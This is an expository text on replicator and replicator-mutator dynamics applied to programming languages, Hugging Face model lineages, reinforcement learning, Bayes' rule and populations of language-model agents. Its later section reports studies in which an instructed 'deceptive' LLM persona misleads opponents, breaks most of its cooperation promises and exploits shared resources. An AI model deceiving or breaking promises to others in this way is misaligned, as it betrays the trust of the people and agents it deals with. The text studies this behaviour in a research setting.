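Valverde and Solé (2015), in *A Cultural Diffusion Model for the Rise and Fall of Programming Languages*, begin with two rival technologies, such as the VHS and Betamax video formats, and suppose that people favour whichever is more common. If x is the share of one of them, their equations reduce to

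dx/dt = 2μx(1 − x)(2x − 1)

where μ is the strength of the preference for the majority, not a mutation rate. This is the replicator equation for two variants with a fitness advantage of 2μ(2x − 1). It behaves like the coordination game with its threshold moved to one half, so a format with 51% of users goes on to win.

For programming languages, Valverde and Solé replace the equation with a simulation, because programmers often use several languages. The simulated programmers are identical, and no language is better than another. Programmers adopt common languages more often than rare ones, and rare languages are more likely to disappear. The simulation reproduces the observed pattern of a few very common languages and many rare ones. This is weak support for the model, since very different processes can lead to similar distributions, as with baby names. The popularity figures also come from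 search-engine hits rather than counts of users or projects.

When people use several variants at once, a variant's share can fall even though nobody stops using it. If 100 programmers all use C and half of them start using Python as well, C's share of all uses falls from 100% to 67%, though it still has 100 users. The replicator equation gets the shares right, because Python's numbers grew and C's did not. But it would be a mistake to extend the curve and predict that C will disappear, because C lost no users to Python.

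### Languages with fixed rules

It isn't obvious what the members of a population are when the subject is a programming language. *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (Crafa, 2015) considers programmers and programs, and prefers programs. Every Java program follows the same rules, since the computer rejects any program that breaks them. Copying errors therefore cannot produce a slightly different Java in the way they can produce a slightly different English. The rules change only when designers publish a new version. Crafa compares small updates, such as Python 3.3.3 to 3.4.0, to mutations, and large ones, such as Java 7 to Java 8, to new species.

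Crafa concludes that, without variation among individuals, it is hard to explain the evolution of languages by changing frequencies in a population. This is a real obstacle to explaining how Java itself changes. It matters much less for competition between Java and Python, because the replicator equation treats all members of a variant as alike anyway. (*Expansion and evolution of the R programming language* looks for variation at a lower level, in the words of a single language that programmers actually use.)

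Crafa also sees no equivalent of drift in programming languages, because they replicate without random sampling. That is true of the replication rules, but chance encounters can still shift a language's share of users, especially when it has few. For example, a beginner's first language may depend on which colleague happens to sit nearby.

Design poses another difficulty, because the replicator–mutator equation treats the appearance of variants and their success as separate processes, but in software the same people often control both. Apple made Objective-C popular by requiring developers to use it for apps on its mobile devices, then released Swift in 2014 to replace it. Crafa expected Objective-C to fade away. A curve fitted to the language's earlier growth could not have predicted this shift, because that growth depended on a decision that Apple could reverse.

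### Family trees and borrowing

Programming language designers routinely take ideas from several older languages. Valverde and Solé tried to reconstruct this history in *Punctuated Equilibrium in the Large-Scale Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015). As Crafa describes the method, they took 347 languages that appeared between 1952 and 2010 and used Wikipedia to list which earlier languages had influenced each one. They then used a method from research on scientific citations to pick each language's most influential parent. The links to these parents form a tree, and the remaining links form a separate network of borrowing.

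The tree has two large branches and several small ones. One large branch contains the imperative languages, in which a program is a series of steps, and the other contains the functional languages, in which a program is built from mathematical functions. This agrees with the known history. But the study traces descent and does not test selection, because a list of influences does not include how many people used each language or why.

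Choosing one parent for each language can also create false patterns. Many languages in separate parts of the tree are object-oriented, meaning they organise programs around bundles of data and code. Valverde and Solé interpret this as convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Crafa suspects that it results from using a tree. If a language took its syntax from one parent and its objects from another, and the tree keeps only the first link, the language seems to have developed objects independently. Crafa is probably right if restoring the discarded links connects most of the later object-oriented languages to an earlier one.

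Borrowing also lets a feature spread more widely than the lineage that introduced it. Crafa points out that functional languages long remained outside the mainstream, but that C++ and Java later adopted one of their main ideas, functions that a program can pass around like data. Counting the users of functional languages would not have shown how widely this feature spread. The basic replicator–mutator equation cannot represent such borrowing, because it gives each new copy a single parent.

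### Families of AI models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. Many of these models are *fine-tuned*, which means that someone took an existing model and trained it further on new data. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of all 1.86 million models on the site. Developers can name the model they started from when they upload a new one, and the researchers used these entries to draw family trees.

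One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members in five generations. Of Granite 3.1's 18 children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are *quantised*, meaning they store their weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some other trees go back nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues compared relatives using only the roughly 191,000 links created by fine-tuning. They left out quantised models and small add-ons called adapters, which rarely have descendants, and merges, which combine two or more parents. The trees also omit any relationship that developers did not record. For instance, two sizes of the model Qwen1.5 count as founders of separate families because each has its own entry as a base model.

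#### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

The comparison measured how much the wording of the models' labels overlapped, with rare terms counting for more. These labels give each model's licence, task, languages and other properties. The comparison did not use the models' weights. Members of the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were also more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two children that each differ from their parent in a random 10% of their traits differ from each other in almost 20%.

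Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if many of them change in the same way. If 90% of a model's children replace a certain label with the same new one, a child matches its parent on that label 10% of the time, while two siblings match 82% of the time. For siblings to match more often than parent and child on a single label, more than half of the children must make the same change.

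Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and *directed*, meaning that it tends to go in one direction. The evidence is good for the models' labels, but it does not show that the developers were all pursuing the same improvement. About 30% of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so shared software may explain part of the resemblance. Changes to Hugging Face's forms also affect what developers report.

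#### Licences that become more permissive

A licence sets out what other people may do with a model. In about 320,000 parent–child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, Laufer and colleagues checked which direction of change was more frequent. They then listed the licences in an order that made as many changes as possible run down the list. This order matches the more frequent direction for 132 of 140 pairs of licences, and 84% of individual changes run down the list. Even if the changes were random, an order chosen to fit the data would fit more than half of them, but probably not this many.

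Google's Gemma licence comes first, followed by two of Meta's Llama licences, and all three restrict how people may use the models. Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions, comes thirteenth. One exception to the trend is the very permissive MIT licence, which comes before the Llama 3.3 licence. Some of the changes may violate the terms of the original licence, and Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

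These results describe mutation and do not test whether permissive licences give models an advantage. Testing that would require comparing how many children or users similar models have under different licences. Permissive licences can spread without any advantage. Suppose 15% of the children of restrictively licensed models switch to a permissive licence, none switch back, and all models have equally many children. Then 56% of a restrictively licensed founder's fifth-generation descendants have permissive licences. In the long run, restrictive licences would survive only if models with them had at least 18% more children than permissively licensed models, or if companies kept releasing new founders with restrictive licences.

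*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, finds that models with open-use licences account for a declining share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly because models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy are replacing them. The two trends can both be real if developers loosen the licence when they modify a model, but most downloads go to a few popular models from companies that restrict use.

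#### What downloads and family sizes leave out

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, while an organisation may download a model once and serve it to a million people. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model is a detector of explicit images rather than a well-known language model. They also found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier of the kind used for journal articles, had 29 times as many downloads as those without. A DOI may make a model more visible or trusted, but people may also prefer models that are already popular and well documented.

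Laufer and colleagues report S-shaped growth in the number of models in each of the ten largest families. But these counts include every model still on the site, even those nobody uses any more, so the curves level off when developers stop making new versions, whether or not they have moved to a competitor. Testing for competition would require tracking the number of models in active use in at least two families over time.

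### When model lineages would follow the equation

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Dalla Riva set out conditions under which populations of models follow replicator–mutator dynamics. The variants are *encodings*. An encoding is the set of distinctions a model makes, such as responding differently to code with matching brackets and code with missing ones. Fitness depends on how well the model performs, and training a successor counts as reproduction. One condition is that the tasks people want models to do stay about the same during the period in question. The table lists the other conditions, with an assessment of how well they hold for models that people share and modify.

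| Condition | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| The encoding stays fixed while the model is in use | Yes for a downloaded file, but not if users adapt the model to each task |
| Fitness depends only on performance, not on how common the model is | Probably not |
| Developers choose parents with probability proportional to fitness | Doubtful |
| Children inherit one parent's encoding, apart from mutations with fixed probabilities | Partly |
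| The next generation depends only on the present one | Doubtful |

Popularity probably affects a model's fitness directly, since people write more guides, add-ons and tools for a common model, which make it easier to modify. Dalla Riva accepts mild frequency dependence, but considers it a serious failure if this dependence changes which models are fittest. A better model could then lose because it started with too few users, as in the coordination game.

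Proportional choice is a weak form of selection. If fitness is a test score, a model with 84 points has only 5% more children than one with 80. A developer who always chooses the top-ranked model would never choose the one with 80. Defining fitness as a steeper function of the score would bring the equation closer to this behaviour but would not reproduce it exactly, because a model's rank depends on which other models are available.

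A merged model inherits from more than one parent, although Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of derived model. *Distillation*, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs, can also carry abilities from one lineage to another without copying the weights. The last condition is that history doesn't matter, but developers remember which experiments failed. They can also go back to an old model that nobody has used for years and that would count as extinct in the equation.

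#### Directed variation speeds up the change

Engineers look for failures in their models and try to repair them, and they copy good ideas from competitors, so their modifications are not random. Dalla Riva treats both habits as harmless departures because they help the population reach the same best encoding sooner. That is reasonable for finding where the population will end up, but it is a problem for predicting shares or measuring fitness.

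Suppose an improved encoding has a fitness advantage of 5% per generation and starts at a share of 1%. Selection alone would take about 94 generations to raise that share to 50%. If engineers also add the improvement to a tenth of the new models in other lineages each generation, the share reaches 50% in about six generations. Someone who attributed the whole increase to selection would estimate an advantage many times too large. This is the same error as mistaking attraction for selection when people retell a story.

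#### A population that meets the conditions

Dalla Riva considers the conditions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market, and tested them on very small language models. Each model had a "recipe", a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of its training text was computer code with brackets. At 0, the model was trained on the same code with the brackets removed. Each model was tested on whether it predicted code with correctly placed brackets better than code with scrambled ones. Models with a recipe of 0 predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 at a recipe of 0.1 and to 0.78 at 1.

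Dalla Riva then let a population of recipes evolve, favouring parents whose models did better on the test. Over 25 generations, the average recipe's score rose from 0.47 to 0.89, with some fluctuation. As in Hintze's most successful method, the offspring inherited instructions for training instead of the trained weights.

The experiment shows that selection can favour an ability that training does not directly reward, since no model received labels marking brackets as correct or incorrect. It cannot show that developers choose parents in this way, because the experimenter imposed the rule for choosing them. Researchers could test this more directly using the dataset that Laufer and colleagues have published. They could measure the performance of many published models and check whether the better ones later have more children than equally popular models that perform worse.

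## Learning algorithms and populations of AI agents

A share can also be a probability inside a single program. When a learner repeatedly chooses between several actions, the actions are the variants, and an action's share is the probability that the learner picks it.

### One learner

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards. Cross proposed one of its simplest rules in 1973, building on a mathematical theory of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s. Let xᵢ be the probability of action i, let r be the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the step size. If the learner picks action i and receives r, then

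xᵢ rises by αr(1 − xᵢ), and the probability xⱼ of every other action falls by αrxⱼ

Under this rule, even a poor action becomes more likely after the learner picks it, as long as it earns some reward. Better actions come to dominate because their probability rises more each time the learner picks them.

To find the average effect, let fᵢ be the average reward from action i. With probability xᵢ the learner picks i, and xᵢ rises by αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it picks some other action j, and xᵢ falls by αfⱼxᵢ. Adding these up gives

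expected change in xᵢ = αxᵢ(fᵢ − m)

where m is the learner's average reward, x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … This is the replicator equation, with α setting the speed.

For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 0.8 and action B a reward of 0.4, the learner picks A with probability 0.3, and α is 0.1. Choosing A raises that probability by 0.056, and choosing B lowers it by 0.012. The expected change is 0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.0084. The formula gives the same result, since the average reward is 0.52 and 0.1 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.52) = 0.0084.

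Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learner's actual path, and not only its average, approaches the replicator equation as the steps shrink. With tiny steps, the learner makes many choices before its probabilities change much, so good and bad luck cancel out, as they do in a large population. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) simulated pairs of learners with a step size of α = 0.001, and the learners followed the replicator paths closely in three games. In Cross's original rule, α is 1, and a single reward of 1 makes the learner repeat the rewarded action forever.

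If two such learners play each other, each one's rewards depend on the other's probabilities. The learners then follow the same equations as two populations in which members of each meet only members of the other, as in the Hawk–Dove experiment with two groups.

Many learning programs also explore on purpose. In Q-learning, a program estimates each action's value and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others. How often it does so depends on a "temperature" τ. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a model in which this exploration adds a second term to the replicator equation. The term acts like mutation because it keeps every action in use. With constant rewards, the probabilities settle in proportion to exp(fᵢ/τ), the same formula as for noisy choice in the laboratory games. At τ = 0.2, the learner in the example would end up choosing A 88% of the time. Ordinary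 Q-learning follows this model only loosely, because it updates just the action it has tried, while in the model it updates all of them at once.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses after new evidence. We multiply each hypothesis's probability by its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Then we divide by the average likelihood:

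xᵢ′ = xᵢLᵢ / (x₁L₁ + x₂L₂ + …)

This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with the likelihood Lᵢ in place of the multiplication factor 1 + fᵢ. Suppose we have three hypotheses about a coin, toss it once and see heads.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood of heads | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads 50% of the time | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.541 |
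| B: heads 60% of the time | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.324 |
| C: heads 75% of the time | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.135 |

The products add up to 0.555, the average likelihood, and dividing each product by it gives the last column. If every later toss also came up heads, the probability of B would peak at 36% after four tosses and then fall as C overtook it, like variant B in the first worked example.

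Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently noticed the correspondence between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation. Harper points out that Bayes' rule is a special case of the equation, because a hypothesis's likelihood doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Shalizi compares updating to selection in a fluctuating environment. Heads favours C and tails favours A, just as wet and dry years may favour different plants.

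In a fluctuating environment, the variant with the highest average fitness may lose. Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time, so none of the three hypotheses is right. The average likelihood is 0.575 under C and 0.530 under B. But likelihoods multiply from toss to toss, so the hypothesis with the highest average *logarithm* of likelihood wins in the long run. That average is −0.653 for B and −0.672 for C, so B eventually takes over. C loses because each tail reduces its share so much.

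A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so Bayes' rule cannot introduce an idea that nobody has thought of. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the analogy between Bayes' rule and replicator dynamics covers only selection without mutation in infinite populations, and that many processes have the same mathematical form without being inference.

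### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options, such as the advice of several forecasters. After each round, it multiplies the probability of option i by exp(ηcᵢ), where cᵢ is the option's payoff and η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(ηcᵢ) / [x₁ exp(ηc₁) + x₂ exp(ηc₂) + …]

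The exponentiated payoff serves as the multiplication factor. If the payoff is the log-likelihood and η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. If η is small, exp(ηcᵢ) is close to 1 + ηcᵢ, and the change in xᵢ is approximately ηxᵢ(cᵢ − m), as in the continuous equation. Unlike Cross's rule, the algorithm requires the payoff of every option, including those it did not choose.

*TacoMAS* (2026) uses this expansion to analyse a team of language-model agents that reorganises itself while it works. It also uses the result that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. This result can fail if an agent's fitness depends on the other agents' weights.

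The steps also matter in games. If two programs play balanced rock–paper–scissors with η = 0.1, any small deviation from equal probabilities grows by about 0.17% per round, doubling roughly every 400 rounds. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) cites proofs that, in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, multiplicative weights moves away from every equilibrium that mixes all the actions. This is the same overshooting that Taylor and Jonker found with separate generations.

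### Chaos between two learners

Two learners can behave unpredictably even when their learning steps are infinitely small. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock–paper–scissors between two players who each follow the replicator equation. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, but a tie gives the first player ε and the second player −ε. Their example is two broadcasters competing for viewers in the same time slot. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, but if both broadcasters show the same kind of programme, more people watch the broadcaster that makes it better.

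The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. We can work out whether they approach it using relative entropy, the measure of distance used earlier for evolutionarily stable states. A player's distance from the equal mixture grows when the player earns more than that mixture would, and shrinks when the player earns less. One player's surplus is always the other's deficit, so the sum of the two distances stays constant, and the players never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

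In a single population playing rock–paper–scissors, two numbers describe the shares, and the only possible path at a fixed distance is a closed loop. Two players need four numbers, so many paths are possible at a constant total distance, and some can be chaotic.

When ties scored zero, the paths in the simulations were regular combinations of cycles. When ε was 0.25, the starting point determined whether the paths were regular or chaotic. Sato and colleagues started both players at 50% rock, gave the second player 25% each of paper and scissors, and varied the first player's initial share of paper. The paths were chaotic when this share was 1%, 2% or 3%, but regular at 4% or 5%. At 1%, the gap between two almost identical starting points grew tenfold about every 47 units of time, so even very precise measurements of the players' strategies would soon be useless for prediction. When ε was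 0.5, the path from the 4% start was also chaotic.

When play is chaotic, each player still earns the same on average in the long run as at the equilibrium, though with larger swings. Sato and colleagues argue that we should perhaps even expect chaos between clever players, because a player whose learning follows a regular pattern is easy to exploit. This is a conjecture, since neither of their simulated players tries to predict the other.

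Learners with fixed step sizes can do worse. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts the harmless chaos reported in 2002 with a model in which many learners share resources. Although their interests are closely aligned, these learners persistently fail to coordinate, and their payoffs are lower than at equilibrium, even on average.

### Which AI agents would spread

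Researchers also use the equation to work out which kinds of AI agent would become common if people kept copying the successful ones. They treat each kind of agent as a variant, measure its payoffs against the others, and use its average payoff as its fitness. The equation then shows which kinds would become more or less common given those payoffs. The result describes a real market only if the kinds of agent stay fixed, agents meet at random, and users copy one another according to payoff.

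In *CoopEval* (2026), the variants are whole language models that play social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Some models do well in the initial mixture, but others outcompete them as each model's share of the population changes. This could happen if an early leader got much of its payoff from playing weaker models that then disappeared. A ranking of models in the initial mixture is therefore a poor guide to which would survive.

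#### Neutral, deceptive and benevolent personas

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave one language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, three personas. The neutral persona had no special instructions. The deceptive persona put its own payoff first and could mislead its opponent. The benevolent persona cared equally about both players' payoffs and did not wish to deceive, but would defend itself if exploited.

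The personas played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where two cooperators get 3 each. Every game had 30 rounds, and in each round every intended action had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. For each of the six possible pairings, including each persona against itself, Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran 15 games in which the agents could send one sentence per round and 15 in which they could not. They then averaged the payoffs per round:

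| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

They do not say whether this matrix comes from the games with or without messages, but it fits their results for games with messages. The benevolent persona earns the most against every opponent, so under the replicator equation it takes over any population that includes it.

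Some of these differences are tiny, and with only 15 games per pairing they could be due to chance. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 random resamples of the games and repeated the analysis on each. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86% of the resamples and a population of deceptive agents in 26%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because both populations can be stable in the same resample, as in the coordination game. With messages, the population moved towards benevolent agents and the deceptive persona died out. A population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the resamples.

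Messages helped because they let honest agents explain a defection and agree to start again. After both players had defected, the neutral persona resumed cooperating 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. The deceptive persona broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, so its opponents had little reason to trust it.

Selection favors the benevolent persona, but even with messages, agents with that persona intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds. Selection also lowers the average payoff, which according to the matrix is 2.33 per agent in an all-neutral population and 1.90 in an all-benevolent one. The benevolent persona's advantage over neutral agents in an all-neutral population is only 0.01.

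Game length may matter too. The agents were told that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another. Games that actually continued with that probability would last 3.3 rounds on average and might produce a different payoff matrix.

Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four agents shared a resource and some had to give up their own harvest to keep it clean. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. It often promised to clean and then harvested instead, and the others could not exclude it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not apply the replicator equation to this game, but these payoffs suggest that deception would spread from small numbers. To spread, a rare deceiver must earn more than benevolent agents do in groups without deceivers. Those agents are unlikely to earn 7.13 each, since no mixed group in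 the study earned more than 11.5 in total.

#### Users who copy successful assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and tell it to act either selfishly or for the group. The three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) and two attitudes make six variants. For each variant and each of three social dilemma games, the model wrote 512 strategies in plain language and translated them into code. The programs then played the games in groups of 4 or 64.

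After each generation, every user looks at one random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. Willis and colleagues use the Fermi rule, which does not generally lead to the replicator equation. But here payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and selection is fairly weak, so the net rate of copying is within 8% of proportional to the difference in payoff. The average change should therefore be close to the replicator equation with a small amount of mutation. Chance also plays a large part, because users copy an equally successful peer half the time.

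The table shows the average outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

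The public goods game shows why large groups do worse. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. The contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If half of all users are group-minded and users are placed randomly in groups of four, one in eight group-minded users will have only group-minded partners, and such groups do well. A random group of 64 almost never consists of one type.

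Random matching is an important assumption here, because users who could choose their partners, or exclude assistants with a bad reputation, might keep cooperation going in large groups. Willis and colleagues also leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they describe their results as indications of risk rather than predictions. The results changed with the strength of selection, but larger groups remained riskier.

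#### AI that complements or replaces human skill

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) treats ways of using AI as the competing variants. People can avoid AI, use it as a *complement* by asking for suggestions while doing most of the work themselves, or use it as a *substitute* that produces most of the work.

The payoffs come from a model instead of measurements. Zhong and colleagues start from Henrich's model of arrow-making, in which everyone imitates the most skilled person but typically falls short by α, with a spread of β. They assume that AI reduces both. In one of their examples, a complement reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while a substitute halves both. The table applies these percentages to a population of 1,000 where α is 5 and β is 1 without AI.

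| Way of using AI | Average skill relative to the person imitated | Improvement per step if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | 2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | 3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | 1.2 |

In a mixed population everyone imitates the same person, so only the first column affects who does better. Users of a substitute have an advantage of about 1.2 over users of a complement, whatever each group's share of the population, and the replicator equation predicts that substitute users take over. But progress depends on the few learners who surpass the person they imitated, and substitute users do this less often because their results vary less. A population of substitute users therefore improves more slowly than one of complement users. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the population of complement users overtook the other after 18 generations.

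Zhong and colleagues report that changing the learning parameters affected only the speed of selection. But the formula for average skill implies that, with the percentages above, complements win even in a mixed population if α is less than about 0.87 times β, because a wide spread then adds more to average skill than accuracy does.

The result changes when matching is not fully random. When Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups and kept 85% of interactions within a group, complements became dominant. The separation gave the complement group time to pull ahead before substitutes could invade, and the other groups then copied it. In a wider set of runs, this happened only when more than about 90% of interactions were within a group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative support from data, so even the direction of selection depends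 on whether AI narrows the spread of results as they assume.

#### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

If new agents revise the strategies they inherit, a change in behaviour need not come from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a donation game for ten generations. The better-performing half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5.

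Selection might explain these changes, but so might attraction, which here would be a tendency to make any strategy more generous, or less generous, when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes could not distinguish the two. The 2026 market study therefore adds a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. Any change that also appears in that condition must come from the rewriting or from drift.
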